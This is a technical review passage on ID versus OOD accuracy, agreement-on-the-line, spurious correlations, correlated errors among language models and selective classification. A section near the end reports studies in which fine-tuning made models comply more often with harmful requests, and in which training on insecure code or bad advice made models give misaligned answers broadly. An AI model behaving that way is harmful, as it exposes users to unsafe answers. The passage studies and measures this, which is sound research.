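ID agreement = 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 90% = 92.7%

OOD agreement = 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 90% = 91.5%.

Agreement falls by about one percentage point, while accuracy falls by 22. On probit axes, a line with slope 1 through this pair of agreement values predicts an out-of-distribution accuracy of about 88% from the in-distribution accuracy of 89.5%, but the true value is 67.5%. Both networks give the same wrong answer on 55% of the minority images.

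The researchers suggest that a shared spurious feature breaks the independence of the networks' errors. But the errors of ordinary networks are not independent either, and in the Gaussian theory the lines match only when the errors overlap by a certain amount. A shared shortcut pushes the overlap above that amount. This explanation also fits the results of *ODP-Bench*, in which agreement ranked models poorly on the CelebA and CheXpert groups where a spurious correlation fails.

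A user who plots agreement for a wide range of networks might notice the bend and distrust the estimate. With a few good networks, the plot covers only a short stretch of the curve, and that stretch looks straight.

### Better on familiar data, worse after the shift

Researchers may see mostly the downward part of such a curve. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for falling trends on Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue patches on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear line. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, using ten seeds and 1 to 10 passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

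For nearly all ten networks, more passes gave slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. ID accuracy varied so little that the trend was hard to see in some plots. The researchers therefore also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that made the members of a set sensitive to different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range, and their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

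Earlier studies missed the falling trends because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the trends disappeared into a vertical streak because large differences between the original networks hid the smaller trend within each one. Selecting every model for high ID accuracy, a common practice, has a similar effect because it removes the models with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. Testing more architectures may not help, since different architectures often learn similar solutions.

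This criticism does not undermine every line. The choice of models can hide a falling trend, but some shifts seem to have no such trend. For example, the partly trained CIFAR-10 networks of Miller and colleagues lay close to the line.

Teney and colleagues also found falling trends on four of five other datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. In one, a small language model sorts abstracts of scientific preprints by subject, and the test abstracts come from a different period. Another, Waterbirds, contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, and its OOD score is worst-group accuracy. A trade-off is less surprising on Waterbirds, because the researchers who built it made the backgrounds misleading on purpose. The result on the abstracts is stronger evidence that such trade-offs occur without deliberate construction. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common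 they are.

They call the cause misspecification, to distinguish it from the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, in which many models fit the familiar data equally well. Under misspecification, the model that best fits the familiar data relies on a feature that is misleading after the shift. The more tightly such data constrain the model, the worse it does on the shifted inputs, and repeated runs could all learn the same unwanted rule.

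### Noisy labels and unstable features

A spurious correlation does not always reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that the trend reverses when the training set contains wrong labels, the network fits all of them, and the data contain a feature whose link to the label is unstable.

Their larger experiment used satellite images from five regions of the world. They sampled the training set so that 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of region and label, and they added label noise with probability 0.5. They kept the original shifted test set, which contains images from later years, and fine-tuned about 400 networks of different designs and widths.

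| Training condition | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Region linked to label, noisy labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Region linked to label, clean labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Region linked to label, noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive but weaker |
| Region not linked to label, noisy labels | Almost none |

The second row matters to the wider debate because the link between region and label did not reverse the trend by itself. The third row covers networks that were narrower, more strongly regularized or stopped early. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color partly predicts the label, gave a similar result. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when label noise was low and moved in opposite directions when it was high.

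Under the proposed mechanism, a network fits wrong labels by putting small weights on many irrelevant features. It has to use irrelevant features because a wrong label conflicts with the ones that determine the class. These weights do limited damage on familiar data, but if a shift moves many of the features in an unfavorable direction, the effects add up. For instance, if 200 irrelevant features have weights of size 0.05, and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 200 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 2.5. The model then classifies as negative every input that previously had a positive score below 2.5.

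Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with random shifts. Suppose that m irrelevant features have weights between τ and M in size, that γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, and that σ measures the random variation of the shift. If no positive score exceeds C, and C is less than mτγ, the shift flips any positive prediction with probability at least

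1 − exp( −m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²) ).

The probability approaches 1 as m grows, and a larger training set can increase m because it contains more wrong labels to fit. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, more data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when a fifth of the labels were wrong, and raised both when the labels were clean.

However, the simulated shifts were unusually adversarial. The researchers computed each one from the trained classifier's weights and moved every irrelevant feature against those weights. The positive trend returned when the shift was nearly perpendicular to the weights, as a random shift would be in high dimensions. The satellite experiment does not have this weakness, because its test set was fixed before any network was trained on the noisy labels. But its labels are very noisy, so it is good evidence that the effect exists and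 weaker evidence that ordinary datasets produce it.

### Test sets that contain opposite trends

A straight, rising line for a whole test set can also hide a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted inputs each model classified correctly. OODSelect then gives every input j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

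correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected inputs) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²

where S is the desired number of inputs and λ sets how strictly the method enforces it. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

The table gives results for large subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column uses ranks instead of accuracies, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| Shifted test set | Share selected | All inputs | Selected | Random, same size | Most misclassified, same size | Selected, by rank |
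|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 70% | 0.85 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.87 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
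| Camera traps at a new location | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Models that did better on familiar chest X-rays did worse on 50,000 of the 71,433 shifted ones. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on outliers, because rank correlations followed similar trends. The table supports this for the X-rays and the comments. But for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so the reversal depends on a few models with extreme accuracies.

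Selection after the fact does not explain the reversals on the X-rays or the comments. Because the method searches tens of thousands of inputs for reversals, it could pick those that weak models happened to get right and strong ones wrong. The researchers therefore selected inputs using 60% of the models, chose settings with another 20%, and computed the final correlations on the remaining 20%. A chance pattern would disappear in models not used for selection. They also selected X-rays using some architecture families and tested the result on others, which weakened the correlation but did not change the conclusion. The random subsets kept the positive trend, so small subset size does not explain the reversals either.

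The reversals are harder to interpret, because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. A reversal on most of a test set may therefore involve only a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a strong model scores 10 points higher than a weak one on 30% of the inputs and 1 point lower on the other 70%. Its overall accuracy is 2.3 points higher, but the correlation on the larger part can still be close to −1.

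Wrong test labels could also produce a reversal without any spurious feature. A better model is more likely to give the true answer to a mislabeled scan, which the test then counts as an error. The same would happen with models held out from the selection. Salaudeen and colleagues use the most misclassified inputs to rule out general difficulty, including uniform label noise. For up to 1,000 X-rays, the correlation on these inputs was exactly 0.00, as it would be if every model misclassified all of them. For 2,500 to 15,000 X-rays, it ranged from −0.22 to −0.44, while OODSelect reached −0.95 or lower. Difficulty alone cannot explain that difference, but a mixture of label errors and other scans might explain some of it.

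Direct evidence of a spurious feature is limited. Scans without any finding made up 39% of a selected set of X-rays and 38% of the full set, so a change in the mix of labels does not explain the reversal. A category of pleural conditions was more common in the selected set (68%) than in the full set (61%). The researchers also had AI models describe how the selected images differed from familiar ones, but found the descriptions inconsistent, including one that mentioned X-rays for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs.

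The researchers also tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on the familiar data, and found correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the selected inputs. This is consistent with the reversals coming from something the other models learned from their shared training data. The researchers warn against taking these correlations as evidence of robustness, because the familiar and selected inputs may both be new to the vision-language models, or may both have been in their training data.

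### Which shifts can reveal a shortcut

A model that relies on a spurious feature will pass any test set that has no shift making the feature misleading. Colored MNIST provides an extreme example of such a shift. In experiments from *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), models did well on digits whose color was linked to the label in the usual direction and badly on digits with the link reversed. Adding a training set with a reversed link made accuracy much more even between the two.

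Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can reliably test whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, which is that the shift must reverse the spurious correlation or make its signal sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Under these conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. They do on most leading benchmarks, so the researchers conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring the benefit of removing spurious correlations.

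The two-class Gaussian task shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Suppose a shape feature and a background feature both have class centers at ±1, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier adds the shape feature to t times the background feature, so t is its reliance on the background. A shift multiplies the background's centers by k. The probit of accuracy is then

(1 + t) / √(1 + t²) before the shift and (1 + kt) / √(1 + t²) after it.

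| Reliance t | ID accuracy | OOD, k = 0.9 | OOD, k = 0.5 | OOD, k = 0 | OOD, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier that does best on familiar data gives the two features equal weight. If the shift weakens the background only slightly (k = 0.9), OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, and relying on the background helps on both distributions. At k = 0.5, OOD accuracy rises and then falls, much like the curves with a turning point. If the background becomes useless or reverses, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. The classifier that is best on familiar data does worse under the shift than one that ignores the background only if k is below √2 − 1, which means the shift must remove more than about 59% of the background's signal.

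The table compares classifiers that differ only in their reliance on the background. If they all share the same reliance, a harmful shift can produce a perfect rising line. Suppose every classifier has t = 0.5 and they differ only in how much weight they give to irrelevant noise. If the background reverses, each classifier's OOD probit is exactly a third of its ID probit, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 1/3. The best classifier's accuracy still falls from 91% to 67%, whereas ignoring the background would have given 84%.

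A rising line is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark contains no harmful shift, unless the models tested differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Experiments by Teney and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may not produce such differences. The practical advice in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* still makes sense, because comparing methods for removing shortcuts requires a test on which removing them helps.

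### Are harmful shifts rare?

The same lines support a more optimistic reading. Many of the shifts in these benchmarks come from real changes, such as new hospitals, later years and other cameras. If models that are more accurate before such changes are nearly always more accurate after them, perhaps the tested shifts are representative and harmful ones are rare. On this view, a benchmark without a reversed correlation is realistic, and a feature that keeps predicting the label in new places is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute a similar position to Wenzel and colleagues, whose large comparison of fine-tuned image models (2022) found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Mania and Sra also explain the lines by arguing that the tested shifts are mild.

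Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a model can score well on average because a biased association, such as one between gender and occupation, holds in both the training and test data. The model still fails people for whom the association is false. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

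The two sides mostly agree on the measurements and disagree about which population of shifts matters. A company that serves many similar hospitals may reasonably care about average accuracy, and the rising line is informative about that. A clinic whose patients resemble the selected X-rays could do worse by choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy. Researchers chose the existing benchmarks partly because suitable data were available, so the share of benchmarks with a rising line can't be used to estimate how often harmful shifts occur in real deployments. That estimate would require labeled data from a representative sample of deployments, including results for small groups within each.

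## Models fine-tuned from a common base, and language models

Most networks in the original agreement-on-the-line experiments were trained from scratch, often for a hundred or more passes through the data. Developers now often start from one large pretrained network and fine-tune it briefly on a smaller dataset. If five teams fine-tune the same base on the same labels, their models start with nearly identical weights and end with similar ones. The models may then make the same mistakes on shifted inputs, in which case agreement would fall much less than accuracy.

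### Three ways to make fine-tuned runs differ

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues tested this by changing one random choice at a time:

- **Starting weights of the final layer.** A classifier built on a pretrained network needs a new last layer, or head, to turn the network's features into class scores. Each run started the head from different random weights.
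- **Data order.** Each run saw the same examples in a different order.
- **Data subset.** Each run trained on its own random 10% of the examples.

They also varied the length of training, to get models with a range of accuracies.

The first tests trained only a linear head on top of a frozen CLIP network, varying the head's random start, the data order or the data subset. Accuracy followed the same line in all three cases, but agreement matched that line only when the random starts differed. When only the data order or subset varied, the agreement line was steeper and close to the diagonal, so pairs of models agreed almost as often on corrupted images as on clean ones. An engineer who estimated accuracy from that line would conclude that the corruption had done little harm.

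The table gives the average error of the resulting ALine estimates as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 60% is six percentage points. The question-answering models were trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on questions about Amazon reviews or Reddit posts. In the sentence-pair task (SNLI), a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

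| Base model and trained part | Shifted test | Random heads | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, head only | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| CLIP, all weights | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 29.4% | 70.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium, all weights | Questions, Amazon | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, all weights | Questions, Reddit | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| BERT, all weights | Questions, Reddit | 8.6% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
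| OPT-125M, all weights | Sentence pairs | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium, head only | Sentence pairs | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Random heads gave the lowest error in every row but the last. Their advantage is large for CLIP with a frozen network, but for BERT their advantage over data order is small. Even the lowest CIFAR-10 errors are high because the averages include corruptions such as Gaussian noise, for which the agreement trend is weak.

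Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of why the head matters so much, but the Gaussian theory suggests a reason. In that theory, different random starts keep the similarity score low enough for the two lines to match. Classifiers that share a start have much of the random part of their weights in common, which raises the score. In the earlier simulation setting, two classifiers with accuracies of 84% and 93% would have a similarity score of about 0.38 with independent random directions and 0.95 with a shared one. When the score is that high, agreement falls far less than accuracy under a shift, as it did for the CLIP heads that differed only in data order.

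Longer training weakens the influence of a shared starting point. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch for up to 200 passes through CIFAR-10, agreement matched accuracy whichever of the three choices they varied. Fine-tuning all the weights of a language model gave results between these and those from training only a head, where the differences were larger.

The choice of what to vary also mattered little when GPT-2 wrote out its answers instead of marking a span of the passage. This task needs no new head, so the researchers randomized the starting values of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. Agreement fell on the accuracy line for all three sources of variation. On the Reddit questions, the errors were 6.6% for both random starting values and data order, and 10.1% for data subsets. The researchers suggest that runs can differ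 enough because the model chooses each word from the whole vocabulary.

Fine-tuning seems to be necessary for strong linear trends. Copies of the language model OLMo-7B saved during pretraining and tested without fine-tuning showed only weak linear trends in both accuracy and agreement.

An agreement rate therefore depends on which sources of randomness the experimenter varied, as well as on the data. Suppose two fine-tuned classifiers agree on 95% of shifted images. If they started from the same head, part of that agreement may come from the head, and runs with different starting heads on the same examples could agree less. Randomizing the head still leaves the pretrained weights fixed, so the experiment cannot measure how much a different base model would have changed the answers.

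### Models from different bases

When models come from different bases, the risk is instead that they agree too little or that some pairs agree much more than others. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters. On both question answering and sentence-pair tasks, all the models lay near one accuracy line, and agreement between pairs of models closely matched that line.

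With such a mixed set, ALine-D's error was 3.6% on both the Amazon and the Reddit questions. Raw agreement was off by about 26% on both, and the confidence method ATC was off by 24% on Amazon and 19% on Reddit. ATC's errors are not directly comparable, because ATC estimated how often answers matched the reference exactly, while ALine estimated F1, which gives credit for partial overlap.

The advantage was less consistent on images, where every model was a linear head on CLIP. On ImageNet-V2, ALine-D's error was 8.4% and ATC's was 3.0%. The main comparison also leaves out shifts where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less. ATC was usually better on those. On ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, for example, its error was 13% and ALine-D's was 50%. A user could have recognized most of these cases from the agreement plot.

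The shared accuracy line for language models is surprising, since image models pretrained on different data often follow different lines. Saxena and colleagues suspect that their language models were pretrained on similar text. The models may also share a line because they were all fine-tuned on the same labeled examples. Pretraining data has a clear effect when language models are compared without fine-tuning.

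### The line between losses

Studies of pretraining usually compare losses, because accuracy is noisy for small models. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. On a test question, researchers can compute the loss on the correct answer alone.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, related the losses of more than 6,000 saved models on pairs of datasets. The losses L_x and L_y on two datasets generally followed

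L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where K and κ are fitted constants, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given pretraining data could reach. Taking logarithms gives

log(L_y − E_y) ≈ κ · log(L_x − E_x) + log K,

which is a straight line with slope κ. Longer training moves a model along it, and runs with different seeds lie on it too. The researchers then changed one choice at a time to see whether the new models fell on the old line.

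The table shows six of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models, while Mamba carries information forward in a running internal state. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web text, and the Pile mixes many sources. MMLU contains exam questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

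| Pretraining data | Design | Loss on general text | Average loss on test tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

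The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same loss on general text, but their average losses on the test tasks differ by 0.74. Switching between Llama and Mamba on the same data changes that average by at most 0.16. Which dataset gives the lower loss depends on the task, with C4 giving a much higher loss than FineWeb-Edu on exam questions but a slightly lower one on everyday scenes.

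Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually moved the line only a little. Model size, the length of text a model could process at once, the learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect. However, some published models lay noticeably off the line for reasons the researchers could not determine, and they cite other work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the main result, reporting that models with equal loss had similar ranges of capabilities even when their designs were randomized, provided the mix of pretraining data stayed the same. It adds that the relation between loss and capability is not always predictable, and that capability does not always improve as loss falls.

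### Equal loss, different behavior after fine-tuning

Models whose losses are linearly related can still differ in ways that appear only later. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 pretraining runs that differed only in their starting weights and data order and reached similar pretraining losses. After fine-tuning on the same task, some generalized to shifted inputs but others never did. The median run was 89% accurate on familiar inputs, and the runs that failed to generalize were as accurate on those inputs as the runs that succeeded.

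The researchers also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 data orders each. For most, data order changed the result far less than the choice of pretrained model did. Only models near the boundary between success and failure varied much. An engineer who repeated only the fine-tuning would therefore usually see consistent results and could wrongly conclude that the task data had determined them.

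Larger models may depend less on the pretraining seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models. This last convergence was faster in larger models, and more reliable for common words than for rare ones.

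A study of cognitive biases also points to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

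Despite this variation, the models grouped more by pretrained base than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for grouping by base and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. Both scores are low, and the main experiment had only two bases. Averaging the three seeds reproduced the original fine-tuned models' biases only moderately well, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

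### How often separate language models make the same mistake

An early measurement suggested that language models from different companies make some of the same errors, even though they have separate pretraining runs and usually different data. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did.

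Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made a much larger comparison using two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
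| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The rate was above chance for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers found no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. In the regression fitted to HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while a common developer adds only 2 percentage points. A common developer matters more on Hugging Face, where it adds 7 points. A common base architecture there adds 8, and the same increase in both models' accuracies adds 5.

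Kim, Garg and colleagues conclude that models may be converging as they improve, but part of the trend could come from the questions. Accurate models get most easy questions right, so the questions that two of them miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. Some questions may also have a wrong answer key, in which case two accurate models would agree on the true answer and the leaderboard would count this as a shared error. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline, and the researchers partly acknowledge this by noting that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others.

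When one model's answers are used as the answer key, another model's measured accuracy is its agreement with that judge, so errors the two models share are counted as correct. In the same study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

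### Does a different model family help?

A 2026 measurement separates the effect of shared errors from the effect of inaccuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open models from five families to judge whether claims were true. Their measure, false agreement, is the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

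false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[ p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ].

The first term is what independent errors would give. The second is the extra overlap from correlation.

The researchers compared model families using probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a true-or-false judgment from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

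The formula shows why pairing models from different families helps so little. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this false agreement to 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, false agreement is 9.5%, almost as high as before. Across the pairs in the study, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate partner matters more than choosing one from another family.

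Adding more models also helps less than one might expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They present each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, the models share an error, because one of the claims is false. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method detected 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' written answers, and 5% to 77% for probes.

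### Repeated fine-tuning and unfamiliar prompts

The closest counterpart to the image experiments would be to fine-tune one language model many times on the same data and compare the runs on prompts unlike that data. Few studies report such comparisons, and most of those use two to five seeds.

The random seed can affect results even on familiar tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variance of accuracy over five seeds reached 18.22 on one language-understanding task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted for a benchmark score. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling of answers did not contribute to this variation.

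In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested a larger change of topic. They fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions from which the safety-related questions had been removed, then gave them 440 harmful requests. With five seeds per setting, fine-tuning always made the models comply more often than before, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed complied with 73% of the requests and the model from another complied with 82%, though some of that difference probably comes from random sampling of the responses.

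Emergent misalignment is a more striking change on unfamiliar prompts. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models, 11 of them with two seeds. The table gives the results for six of the models. Each number is the alignment score after training on secure code minus the score after training on insecure code, so a positive number means the model was less aligned after training on insecure code.

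| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

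The study counts the first two models as consistently misaligned and the next three as inconsistent, because only one seed gave a statistically significant effect for each of those three. The label "inconsistent" overstates the disagreement between seeds, since all three models had positive differences with both. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it doubled from one seed to the other for Llama-3.1-70B, and two seeds are too few to estimate the spread.

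Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule instead of the seed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and found no run that fit the advice as well as another but behaved clearly better on other inputs. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell, much as image classifiers move along an accuracy line. However, every run shared the same base and data, so the runs covered few of the models that could fit the advice. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which a model could learn the narrow behavior alone, but training reached the broad behavior much more easily. In that case, the training procedure as well as the examples favored broad misalignment.

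Changing the data changes the amount of misalignment too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. With only one model per dataset, these differences could come from the topic, variation between runs, or both. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that the misalignment may partly reflect artifacts of the datasets and tests.

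These comparisons use average scores. Two runs that each misbehave on 27% of prompts could do so on the same prompts or on largely different ones. Retrained ImageNet networks, for example, gave different labels to many images despite having almost identical accuracy. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the runs prompt by prompt, with several responses to each prompt from each run to separate the effects of training from those of random sampling.

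## What agreement shows about how tightly data constrains behavior

Suppose a team finds that five fine-tuned models give the same answer to every prompt it tests. To find out whether the data or the training procedure causes this agreement, the team has to consider all the models that fit the data, including those that the training procedure never produces.

### The disagreement region

The version space is the set of models in a class that fit the training data. Its disagreement region is the set of inputs that at least two of these models label differently. On all other inputs, the data and the choice of class together determine the label.

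The University of Washington's *Binary Classification* lecture gives an example with seven labeled points on a plane and straight lines as the possible classifiers. Many lines separate the two kinds of point correctly. If a new point falls on the same side of all these lines, a learner can infer its label without requesting it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, build a classifier on this idea. Given a class of models, it labels an input only if all the models that fit the training data agree on the label, and otherwise declines to answer. If the class contains a model that is right on every input, that model is among those that fit the training data, so every label the classifier gives is correct.

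No other strategy with the same guarantee can label more inputs. If a strategy labels an input in the disagreement region, at least one model that fits the data contradicts that label, and that model could still be the correct one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener call the share of inputs that the classifier answers its coverage. For a finite class of |F| models and m training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

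coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · ( |F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ).

With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the classifier answers at least 93% of inputs. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary learning, where a model answers every input, replaces |F| · ln 2 with ln |F| and limits the error rate of any model that fits the training data to about 0.1%. A model can therefore be right on nearly all inputs even if the data determine the label for noticeably fewer of them.

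The gap can be much larger. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs and 1,000 models, each of which labels a different input "positive" and all the others "negative". The training data contain 400 of the inputs, all labeled "negative", so 600 models still fit. On each unseen input, one of these models answers "positive" and the other 599 answer "negative", so the disagreement region covers 60% of inputs. Yet any two of these models agree on 99.8% of all inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class of this kind to show that their bound is close to the best possible.

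For an infinite class of models, coverage can be zero. In another of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples, the models are again straight lines, and the positive and negative inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other. Between any two neighboring training points, the arc bulges past the straight segment that joins them, so some line can separate a new point there from every training point with the same label. The cautious classifier therefore has to decline every new input, even though a line fitted to many points would rarely be wrong. This result depends on the shape of the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a useful coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions.

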